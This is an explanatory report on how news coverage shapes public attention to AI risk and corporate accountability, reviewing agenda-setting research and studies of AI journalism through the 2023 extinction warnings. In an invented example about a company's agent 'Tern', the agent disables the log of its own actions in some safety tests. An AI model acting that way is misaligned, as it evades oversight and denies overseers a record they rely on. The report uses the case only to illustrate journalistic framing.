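# Media attention and public concern about long-run AI risks and AI company decisions

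## How issues gain and lose public attention

Long-run AI risk is the possibility that future artificial intelligence systems will cause large-scale harm, up to loss of human control over them and human extinction. A handful of companies make most of the decisions that affect this risk, such as which models to train, when to release them, and which safety promises to keep. Few outsiders see these decisions being made. Everyone else hears about them from the news or from someone who follows it, so the amount and slant of coverage could well affect whether a company or a government ever has to explain its actions.

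Researchers have studied for more than fifty years whether news coverage changes what the public thinks about, and whether public attention changes what officials and firms do. The evidence about the public is fairly strong and includes randomised experiments. The evidence about officials is thinner, though one study of disaster relief comes close to settling the question within that narrow field. Most of this work predates any wide public argument about AI, and systematic studies of AI coverage are recent.

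### Agenda-setting

Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues. Agenda-setting occurs when more coverage makes an issue seem more important. This is a more modest claim than saying that coverage persuades people. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, took the distinction from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

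During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote. They asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political content of nine news sources that served the town, including local papers, the *New York Times* and two networks' evening news. They counted an item as major if it was long or prominent, which for television meant a story that ran at least 45 seconds or was one of the three leads. Across the main campaign issues, such as foreign policy, law and order and civil rights, the correlation between how much major items emphasized each issue and how much voters did was +.967, where +1 would be a perfect match.

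The candidates had pushed quite different issues. Foreign policy made up 64 per cent of the issue coverage of Hubert Humphrey's Democratic ticket and 26 per cent of George Wallace's. Yet in 18 of 24 comparisons, the issues that voters leaning towards one candidate thought important matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own side. This is evidence against the idea that people simply picked out the coverage that suited them.

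The correlation of +.967 is startlingly high but easy to over-read, because it rests on a handful of issues and compares a town's voters as a group with a set of media as a group, at one moment. It also doesn't show the direction of influence. Editors might cover what readers already care about, or a war might change the priorities of both editors and voters without either group influencing the other. McCombs and Shaw responded that voters had hardly any other way to follow a national campaign, and that journalists' news judgement usually differs from their audience's. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't test the direction of influence, and McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting. More correlations do not solve this problem. In a later review, McCombs reported that the vast majority of such comparisons produce correlations of +.50 or better,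 and that news magazines' coverage over the whole of the 1960s correlated at +.78 with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem.

To establish that news coverage affects public concern, researchers have to change the news and measure the effect. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) did this in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to watch newscasts on four successive days, and told them that the study was about how the public evaluates news programmes. The tapes were presented as recordings of the previous evening's newscast, but the researchers had altered them. In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw newscasts with four added stories, eighteen minutes in all, about weaknesses in American defence. Another 15 saw newscasts with no defence stories. Everyone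 rated eight national problems beforehand and again a day after the last broadcast. Defence rose from sixth place to second among those who saw the defence stories and did not change position in the other group.

In a second experiment, with groups of 14 or 15, pollution rose from fifth place to second in importance and defence from sixth to fourth. Inflation did not move, probably because participants had initially rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20. Scores changed less than the ranks suggest. On a scale from 4 to 20, people who watched pollution stories finished by rating pollution about 1.5 points higher than their first answers predicted.

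Iyengar and colleagues also found that coverage of a problem changes the standard by which people judge a leader, an effect they called priming. In the second experiment, viewers' ratings of President Carter on defence correlated at .88 with their ratings of his overall performance if they had seen the defence stories, and at .53 if they had not. The pattern was less regular in the first experiment. Viewers who knew more about politics tended to argue mentally with the stories and shifted less. Priming may matter more for accountability than the rankings do. A company faces different pressure when the public judges it by its safety record rather than its products, even if opinions about its safety are the same.

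These experiments used very small groups of paid volunteers in a university office, and the measurements stopped after a day. Iyengar and Kinder's book *News That Matters* extended the work with a series of experiments that supported the same conclusion. In *Messages Received*, Bartels called laboratory studies of this kind the most convincing demonstrations of media effects to date, but warned that their results might not apply to ordinary life.

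King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran a field experiment with American news outlets. Over nearly five years they recruited 48 mostly small outlets, 33 of which took part in the main trial. In each run, the researchers chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and a pack of two to five outlets agreed on a subject within it and prepared articles. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly selected one for the pack to publish in. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted Twitter posts on the whole policy area. This is a demanding measure because the articles covered only a small part of that area.

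Posts rose by 19.4 per cent on the first day. The effect shrank each day and was gone by about the sixth. In total, the articles caused about 13,166 extra posts per run, equal to 62.7 per cent of an average day's volume or 10.4 per cent of the whole week's. The increase came from more people joining in rather than the same people posting more, and Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position.

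This is a large effect for about three small outlets, and the randomisation makes it hard to attribute to other causes, but it is also short-lived. King and colleagues mostly chose quiet weeks and ruled out breaking news, so their estimates do not show what happens when a story competes with other major news. They measured discussion, not whether officials or executives acted differently.

### Framing

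Two stories of equal length and prominence can leave readers wanting opposite things if they frame the issue differently. A writer frames an issue by selecting some parts of it and making them prominent, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral evaluation or recommended treatment. This is the standard definition, which the communication scholar Robert Entman gave in 1993 and Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes.

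Suppose a company postpones a new model because it failed an internal safety test. A reporter can present this as responsible engineering, which gives readers little to demand. The same facts can support a story about a dangerous product, with regulation as the obvious remedy, or a business story about a firm losing ground to its rivals, in which shareholders are the people affected. All three stories draw attention to the company, and a count of articles would not distinguish them, but only the story about a dangerous product gives a legislator much reason to write a letter.

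### Surges, cascades and quiet

Attention rarely climbs steadily. The economist Anthony Downs described its usual path as an issue-attention cycle, in which public interest in a problem rises suddenly and then fades, often with the problem unsolved. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divided the cycle into five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, bad conditions exist and may alarm experts, but the public has not noticed.
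2. In the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, some event brings the problem to notice, and people feel confident that society can fix it.
3. People then realise the cost of significant progress, including the fact that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Intense interest gradually declines, through discouragement or boredom or because another issue is entering its own second stage.
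5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, though agencies and programmes set up during the surge often carry on.

Downs thought the cycle was most likely where only a minority suffers from a problem, where the majority or some powerful group benefits from its causes, and where the problem offers little drama once the novelty is gone. The cycle is more a description than a theory, and it gives no way to predict how long a stage will last. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in the records of American government organisations and found that organisational activity peaked either in the period of peak public concern or in the one immediately after. If that holds for AI, the months right after a surge in concern are the time to look for new agencies or rules, and a quiet year afterwards does not mean that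 the surge had no lasting effect.

The second stage often begins with what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that puts a problem before the public and officials at the same time. Thomas Birkland stressed this simultaneity in *After Disaster* (1997), the main study of such events. Officials and lobbyists usually know about a problem long before voters do and can manage how it comes out, but an accident removes that advantage. The US Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Long-run AI risk fits this pattern poorly because the harm lies in the future and can't be filmed. Resignations, leaked documents and public warnings may partly serve the same purpose, though presumably less well.

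Repetition can also be self-reinforcing, a process that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Those who know little about a risk take other people's alarm as evidence, and some who privately doubt it keep quiet for fear of seeming callous. Each person who repeats the claim makes it easier to recall and harder to dispute openly. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a buried chemical dump, where they believed public alarm far exceeded the evidence of harm.

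A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so calling a wave of concern a cascade does not refute it. Both "AI could end humanity" and "talk of extinction is a marketing trick" might spread this way. It is more useful to check how many independent sources a repeated claim comes from, since fifty articles that trace back to one interview amount to one piece of evidence.

Governments still make policy on issues that get little media coverage. Political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for policy made while the public is not watching, when organised business has the most influence. His book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the politics of corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan. On questions that voters ignored, managers' organisations mostly got the rules they wanted, because they had expertise that legislators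 lacked and were often the only participants who cared about the outcome. This advantage weakened when an issue drew a lot of public attention. Rules may well pass with little coverage, so it is useful to ask who wrote them.

### Crowding out

An evening newscast has a fixed length, so more time for one story leaves less for others. Crowding out is the loss of coverage when other news competes for the same space and time. It is hard to show that crowding out changes what governments do. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more aid, and officials who already plan to help may tip off reporters, so coverage and aid would rise together even if news had no influence.

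In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied whether competing news affects disaster relief. They examined 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002, about one in five of which received relief from the US government's foreign disaster office, and looked at what else was on the news at the time. The dates of the Olympic Games are unrelated to how much help disaster victims need, so if disasters during the Games get less relief, the most likely reason is that the Games reduced their news coverage.

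In May 1999, for example, a storm in India killed a reported 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American network news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no US government relief. About a year earlier, a similar storm in India had killed 250 people when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which releases aid.

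Eisensee and Strömberg measured competition on ordinary days using "news pressure", the number of minutes that the typical network newscast gave to its top three stories. On the day of O. J. Simpson's acquittal in 1995, the three main networks averaged 16.5 minutes, and NBC covered nothing else. The researchers averaged news pressure over the 40 days after each disaster. An extra 2.4 minutes lowered the chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3.

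They also translated the effect into deaths. In their model the probability of relief rises by 0.0442 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number killed, and falls by 0.0078 for each extra minute of news pressure. Their calculation set the lowest news pressure, 4.42 minutes, against the highest, 14.19. The gap of 9.77 minutes costs a disaster 0.0078 × 9.77 = 0.076, or nearly 8 percentage points. The number of deaths needed to make up the difference follows:

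ratio of deaths = exp(0.076 ÷ 0.0442) = exp(1.72) ≈ 5.6

All else equal, a disaster that kills 100 people in the quietest news period has the same chance of American relief as one that kills 560 in the busiest. A disaster that kills about 300 people during the Olympics has the same chance of relief as one that kills 100 at an ordinary time.

The multiplier makes the effect sound larger than the underlying change in probability because relief responds weakly to the death toll. Ten times the deaths adds only about ten percentage points to the chance of relief, so it takes many more deaths to offset even a moderate disadvantage from competing news. Competing news also affects some disasters more than others. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was certain to get aid whatever else was on television, and many small landslides were never going to get any. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage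 raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 percentage points on average, but by around 70 points, with a wide margin of error, for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. This suggests that competing news matters most for AI stories of middling importance. A catastrophe would be covered on any day, while coverage of a company's quiet change to a safety document might depend on what else happened that week.

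Even on a slow news day, some kinds of harm get less coverage than others. The same authors estimate that a food shortage must kill 38,920 people for every one killed by a volcano to have an equal chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found a similar pattern in cross-border reporting. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires drew heavy attention, while floods, droughts and extreme temperatures drew less. Slow harms without a single dramatic moment tend to get less coverage, and long-run AI risks may face the same problem because they consist mostly of forecasts.

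Eisensee and Strömberg found that networks were about 7 per cent more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. They had expected that one disaster might instead tire audiences of the next. Coverage of one story can apparently make coverage of related stories more likely, so a busy month of AI news need not crowd out any particular AI story.

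The study did not establish why coverage influenced officials. Voters may have lobbied, politicians may have wanted good publicity, or officials may have taken a broadcast as a sign that the public cared. In the last two cases, a government can respond to the news before public opinion changes.

### Information overload

Information overload occurs when people or institutions receive more information than they can process and therefore skip or simplify much of it. Unlike crowding out, which happens in the newsroom, overload affects the audience, so few people may take in even a front-page story.

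In the Reuters Institute at Oxford University's yearly survey of news audiences, 40 per cent of respondents in 2025 said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29 per cent in 2017. The 2025 survey, published in the Digital News Report, covered 48 countries and territories. Avoiders most often said that news spoiled their mood, and 31 per cent of them said the amount of it wore them out. These figures are self-reported, and someone who avoids war coverage may still read about technology. Even so, a count of published articles probably overstates how much news the public takes in, and by more than it did a decade ago.

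Institutions also get overloaded. A legislative committee with a few staff members can follow only so many technical disclosures, and a company that publishes hundreds of pages at once may get less scrutiny than one that publishes ten.

### Measuring attention

"The story got a lot of attention" can mean at least five different things, and they often disagree.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
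|---|---|---|
| Story counts | How much outlets published | Readers may skip the stories; the choice of keywords decides what counts |
| Searches | How much people went looking | Google Trends gives figures relative to a peak, so a tall spike may hide a small total |
| Post views | How often a platform displayed a post | One person can account for many views, and a display is not a reading |
| Stated concern | What people answer when a pollster raises the issue | Agreement costs nothing, and no other issue competes |
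| "Most important problem" answers | What people name without prompting | A rise from 1 to 2 per cent between two polls of 1,000 people may be chance |

Stated concern and "most important problem" answers are easy to confuse because both come from polls. In an invented country with ageing dams, a pollster asks 1,000 people whether the dams worry them, and 720 say yes. The pollster also asks the same people to name the most important problem facing the country. Of the 1,000, 340 name prices, 210 health care, 160 immigration, 10 the dams, and 280 other issues. Concern about the dams is 72 per cent and their salience is 1 per cent, which is consistent because people can worry about the dams and still think another problem is more important.

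Suppose a dam fails and leads the news for two weeks. In the next poll, 760 people say that dams worry them, and 90 name dams when asked an open question about the country's most important problem. Concern, measured by the first question, has barely changed, but salience, measured by the second, has risen ninefold. Three months later the 90 may have fallen back to 15, with concern still near 750. A minister who followed only one of these questions would see either a steady public mandate or a passing panic, depending on which one it was.

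American environmental politics offers a parallel. Bosso and Guber describe how a weak economy and the war on terrorism protected the president from public disapproval of his environmental record, and how environmentalists struggled to turn concern into support for candidates. Polls about AI, including those of autumn 2026, should be read with similar care, because asking people how worried they are about AI doesn't show where it ranks among their worries.

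### Three levels of scrutiny

Attention matters for accountability only if someone has to act on it. Scrutiny means outside demands on a developer or a government, and it has three levels, ranked by how hard the demands are to avoid.

Public questions are the lowest level. They include a reporter's inquiry, an open letter, a senator's request for information and most of what happens at a hearing. The target can decline to answer, though doing so can be embarrassing.

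Voluntary promises sit one level above them. An organisation publicly commits to do something or refrain from it, which gives critics a text to hold it to. For example, a company making a pause commitment publishes a promise to stop training or releasing models if stated safety conditions are not met, though it can later rewrite that promise.

Binding duties come from statutes, regulations, court orders, permit conditions and enforceable settlements. An outside body can penalise an organisation for breaching these duties, and the organisation cannot release itself from them.

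Drawing the boundaries between levels takes some judgement. A legislator's letter counts as a question, while a subpoena for the same documents counts as a binding duty, though a narrow one. A framework that a government calls voluntary stays at the middle level unless refusal brings a real penalty, in which case it isn't voluntary. The ranking measures only how firmly a demand binds a company, not how much good it does. A law requiring a company to file a yearly form outranks a sincere promise to halt a dangerous project, though most people would prefer the promise if they could be sure the company would keep it.

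Showing that public attention caused any of this takes a further step. A law that follows a surge of coverage may have been in draft for a year beforehand, and a company may change a policy because of a lawsuit or a coming share sale. Eisensee and Strömberg could use thousands of disasters and the timing of the Olympics to separate the influence of news from other causes. For AI companies, there are perhaps a dozen episodes worth comparing, and their timing was not randomly assigned. Much of the argument therefore depends on distinguishing what officials and companies had already begun before the story broke from what they did only afterwards.

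## What news coverage says about AI risk

Most news about the harms of AI is about jobs, deception, privacy and bias. A small share is about existential risk, the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently escape its control. The most direct estimate of that share is about 7 per cent of articles that report any harm, but it comes from a study with real weaknesses.

### Existential risk and other harms

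Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, searched GDELT, a worldwide database of online news, for English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They couldn't access most of the results because of paywalls and dead links, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They then used GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to summarise every harm that an article attributed to AI. It found at least one in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers read 1,060 of the summaries, chose categories, and had the model sort the rest.

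Societal risks appeared in 50.6 per cent of the 16,312 articles. These were mainly economic harms such as job losses (25.3 per cent of articles) and the use of AI to deceive or manipulate people (18.5 per cent). Legal and rights-related risks, mostly privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 per cent. Psychological effects, such as over-reliance on chatbots, appeared in 14.2 per cent, dangerous or abusive content in 8.3 per cent, existential risk in 7.2 per cent and environmental damage in 1.9 per cent. One article can count in several categories.

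Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 per cent of the AI articles in the collection. This count includes passing mentions, so articles mainly about human extinction are presumably rarer.

The model's sorting was mediocre. Against the researchers' own labels, it scored 0.60 on F1, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only the six of twelve categories in which the model caught at least 70 per cent of the true cases. Existential risk was one of them, but some of the six still contained many false alarms. With errors of this size, the true figure could be 5 or 10 per cent, but it is unlikely to be 40.

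*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team of Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, covers the same months in six countries. They gathered 31,252 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, of which 12,385 reported a harm. This time GPT-4o sorted the harms into the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and scored 0.90 on a test sample of 300. This study is more accurate, but it can't be used to answer the question about existential risk because its "AI system safety, failures and limitations" domain groups human extinction with chatbots whose guardrails break easily.

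Coverage of the other harms varied by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6 per cent of the South African articles and 25.1 per cent of the Israeli ones. The share of articles mentioning misuse by malicious actors ranged from 31.1 per cent in the United States to 38.6 per cent in Australia. British outlets mentioned misuse slightly more often than economic harm, while American outlets did the reverse.

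Two other counts come closer to long-run risk, though each defines it differently. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read all 74 opinion pieces about AI that they found in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Long-term risk, meaning hypothetical or existential threats, was part of the core argument in 11 pieces. Another 31 argued about short-term risks, and 32 were not about risk. One academic, a mathematician, wrote four of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and politicians wrote none of them.

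*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report for public-relations professionals by the media-monitoring firm CARMA, covers 6,006 articles from 500 large outlets between January and June 2026. Of the reasons for distrusting AI that appeared in the articles, job losses made up 20 per cent, misinformation 19, cybercrime 18, loss of privacy 15, and AI "operating beyond meaningful human oversight" 13. Lack of oversight had been the leading risk in the firm's 2025 coverage.

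| Study | Material | Nearest category to long-run AI risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles reporting a harm, 2022–24 | Existential risks | 7.2% of articles |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 articles reporting a harm, 2022–24 | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% of US articles; 21.4% of Israeli |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | 74 Swedish opinion pieces, 2000–23 | Long-term risk | 15% of pieces |
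| Sanchis | 6,006 articles from large outlets, early 2026 | AI beyond meaningful human oversight | 13% of reasons for distrust |

Averaging these figures or reading them as a trend would be a mistake. A welfare office that lets software reject claims unsupervised has an oversight problem, but it does not threaten human survival. Opinion pages also attract people with an argument to make, so long-term risk is likely to appear there more than on news pages.

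Coverage of AI risk in general has grown. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, counted *Wall Street Journal* articles that contained both an AI term and a word for risk or uncertainty. Their share of the newspaper's coverage rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025. The measure is broad, since "fear" and "crisis" count as risk words and an article about nervous investors would qualify. Shen used software to group the articles into 18 recurring topics, kept the 14 that dealt with harms from AI, and compared their vocabulary with the MIT domains. None matched the domain that includes loss of control. The *Journal* published articles about human extinction, but they did not form a separate topic.

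### Left and right in the United States

Allaham and colleagues also compared 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets, using political ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm in 25.7 per cent of their articles, compared with 36.7 per cent for left-wing outlets. But right-wing outlets more often mentioned misuse (43.1 per cent compared with 36.2) and discrimination or toxic content (36.1 per cent compared with 24.9).

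The last of these gaps is less surprising given what the articles covered. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match. Legislators could therefore all support a congressional hearing on "AI bias" while disagreeing about which biases it should address.

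When covering system safety, left-wing outlets mostly wrote about unreliable products, while right-wing outlets mostly wrote about mass harm, extinction and loss of control. The 27-country data show a similar difference, with existential risk appearing in 9.1 per cent of right-wing articles and 6.8 per cent of left-wing ones. These findings suggest a partisan difference but don't measure it reliably, because the American right-wing sample has fewer than 500 articles and many subscription papers are missing.

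### How a story gets made

Reporters need a peg, an event that gives them a reason to write about a subject now. AI companies can create one whenever they choose by launching a product. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), a study of eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets, found that nearly 60 per cent of articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A gradual change in a company's safety practices provides no such event, so a reporter who wants to write about it has to find a peg elsewhere.

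A company launching a model gives reporters a press release, a demonstration and an executive to interview, while an independent researcher may need weeks to test the same model. In the British study, industry provided a third of the sources, nearly twice as many as academia and six times as many as government, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Elon Musk alone appeared in 12 per cent of articles. Academic sources can also have company ties, which Brennen, Schulz and colleagues addressed in a follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019).

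The subject a reporter usually covers affects whom they call for a second view. Business reporters call analysts, and defence reporters call former officials. Canadian researchers found that their country's media treated AI more as business news than as science or technology. J. Scott Brennen, who led the British work, pointed out that newspapers had been cutting specialist science and technology reporting. A reporter who covers AI once a month is poorly placed to dispute a company's account of a test.

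An editor often writes the headline instead of the reporter, and many people see only the headline. A careful story about a modest test result can run under a headline about rogue machines or a share price.

These choices can produce different stories from the same facts. Suppose an invented company, Corvane, releases an AI agent called Tern. The press release announces that Tern costs 40 per cent less than the previous version. A 90-page technical document, published the same morning, reports that Tern gave wrong tax advice to 3 per cent of trial users and switched off the log of its own actions in 7 of 500 safety tests. Corvane also sells to the defence ministry and rents some of its computers abroad. From these facts, four reporters could each write a different story, and all four could be accurate.

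| Frame | Opening sentence | Question for Corvane |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Corvane cut the price of its AI agent by 40 per cent on Tuesday, adding to the pressure on larger rivals. | Can you make a profit at that price? |
| National security | An AI agent made by a defence ministry supplier runs partly on computers overseas. | Could a foreign government copy or tamper with it? |
| Consumer harm | A new AI agent gave wrong tax advice to three in every hundred people who tried it. | Who pays the fine when a customer follows bad advice? |
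| Loss of control | An AI agent released on Tuesday disabled the record of its own actions in 7 of 500 tests. | What test result would have stopped the release, and who would have decided? |

The business reporter can write a story by lunchtime from the press release and one phone call. The story about loss of control requires a reporter who reads the technical document and knows that 7 in 500 is worth asking about. It is also the only one of the four stories about whether Corvane should have released Tern at all. That question bears directly on pause commitments, and a company that is never asked it has little reason to prepare an answer.

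Real coverage mixes these frames, and people in the industry disagree about them too. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals, conducted in 2021 and 2023. They identified several main disputes, including whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

### Does coverage repeat industry claims?

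In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, argued that companies and their spokespeople mostly set the direction of coverage, which "often takes claims at face value". Even a reporter who writes a worried article can accept a company's word for what its product can do, and describing a product as powerful enough to frighten its makers is good advertising for it. If companies choose the topic and timing of coverage and provide most of the quotes, they shape the debate before people take sides.

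The evidence on sourcing supports Nielsen well. Sanchis found that chief executives made up 30 per cent of the leading commentators in early 2026 and other senior executives another 25 per cent. Academics made up 14 per cent, and campaign groups and think tanks 3 per cent. Sanchis's method differs from the British study's, so it is uncertain whether industry's share has grown since 2018, but there is no sign that it has shrunk.

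Evidence on tone is more mixed. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies, which mostly found that coverage evaluated AI positively and framed it in economic terms. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) hand-coded 498 articles on AI in Danish companies and rated 47 per cent of them positive. CARMA also rated 47 per cent of worldwide coverage positive in early 2026, and 28 per cent negative. A year earlier, the figures were 57 per cent positive and 13 per cent negative. Coverage was quickly becoming more negative even before the autumn of 2026, which none of these counts cover.

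Leading newspapers seem more sceptical than average. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined three prominent American dailies and found a cautious tone and more interest in present uses than in speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Nielsen would predict this, but minor product news may simply be both positive and too unimportant for reporters to seek a critic's view.

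A study of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023 also rejected the charge of simple hype. But it found that the papers tended to present AI as inevitable and only its course as uncertain. João Magalhães, one of the two researchers, argued in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* that this served the interests of big technology companies. This criticism may hold up better than the charge of hype. If AI is coming whatever anyone does, there is little point in asking why a particular company went ahead.

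### Does fear sell?

The opposite complaint is that journalists favour stories of doom because they attract readers. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied technology coverage for two decades, argues this in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. A Microsoft executive said that a *New York Times* reporter's unsettling conversation with the company's Bing chatbot in February 2023 became one of the paper's most-read stories ever. A *Guardian* journalist said that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. An essay in the *Financial Times* about "God-like AI" was the site's most-read story on the day it appeared. Figures like these can give editors a reason to run such stories even if they don't believe the predictions.

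Weiss-Blatt adds that reporters rarely explain who is behind the warnings. Many come from people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it will do the most good, or to the overlapping rationalist community around the web forum LessWrong. A few very rich donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have funded much of the work. Readers would want to know if an oil company had funded a climate study, and the same standard seems fair here. It should also apply to executives who own shares in the companies they praise.

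Existential risk is absent from 93 per cent of articles about AI harms, so the charge that the press is obsessed with doom does not hold for AI journalism as a whole. Weiss-Blatt cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13 per cent concerned positive uses of AI, but the other 87 per cent includes neutral headlines and headlines about everyday worries as well as those about catastrophe.

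Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared AI news with other news from the same outlets. They used 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and 4,000 articles that their search had caught but that were about something else. Language models rated the tone of each article and identified its moral, such as "be careful" or "work together". They estimate that 33.1 per cent of North American articles about AI were negative, more than double the rate in any other region, but so were 40.8 per cent of North American articles about other things. North American stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral about AI, though the gap fell to 5.0 points after adjusting for tone. These results suggest that most of the apparent alarm about AI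 in North American coverage reflects the negative tone of North American news in general.

Still, a count of articles can't fully answer a complaint about what people read. Suppose that 7 of every 100 articles on AI harms mention existential risk, and that each of the 7 draws five times as many readers as each of the other 93. Those 7 would then get 35 of every 128 readings, or 27 per cent. The multiplier comes from one pair of *Guardian* articles and is probably too high for an average, and all three of Weiss-Blatt's readership examples are hits from 2023. But the calculation shows how a small number of articles on existential risk could make up a fairly large share of what people read. Settling the question would require readership figures, which publishers mostly don't release.

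The two complaints overlap, since some of the most quoted people warning of catastrophe run AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had 4 per cent of the coverage of AI leaders in 2025 and 17 per cent in the first half of 2026, behind only Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Sanchis attributes the rise to Anthropic's public clashes with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI. Nielsen's and Weiss-Blatt's complaints would both apply to an article that quotes only Amodei on catastrophic risk.

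### Coverage and public attention

Very little research examines how AI coverage relates to what the public notices. Even Bruinsma and colleagues, who started from agenda-setting theory, did not measure public attention and relied instead on earlier Swedish evidence of agenda-setting on other subjects.

CARMA's survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries gives some reason to doubt that the public simply follows the tone of the news. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who named trust as their strongest feeling about AI rose from 28 to 33 per cent, while signs of trust in the coverage fell from 35 to 26 per cent. Sanchis suggests that people increasingly judge AI by using it. That is plausible for chatbots and bookkeeping software, but less so for loss of control, which people can't test for themselves. In the same survey, 40 per cent of people picked AI operating beyond human oversight as a serious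 risk, and most of them must have learned about it from the news, fiction or each other.

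## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the charge of distraction

The idea that AI could wipe out humanity reached a wide public over about ten weeks in the spring of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check.

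The press launch followed on 29 March, when the letter had just over 1,100 signatories. Kahn (2023) opened his *Fortune* article with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total later passed 31,000, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

On 1 May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI, confirmed that he had left Google. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google". Hinton had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He also worried about convincing fakes and lost jobs. He said Google had acted "very responsibly".

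The shortest warning, a single sentence, came on 30 May in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

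Campaign groups created two of these three stories and chose when to release them, and famous names gave reporters a reason to cover them. The warnings got into the papers even though there was other big news at the time. A New York grand jury indicted Donald Trump the day after the letter's press launch, and Congress was voting on the debt ceiling in the week of the one-sentence statement. GPT-4 probably helped, since a new product that readers could try for themselves made it easier to interest them in a story about its successors.

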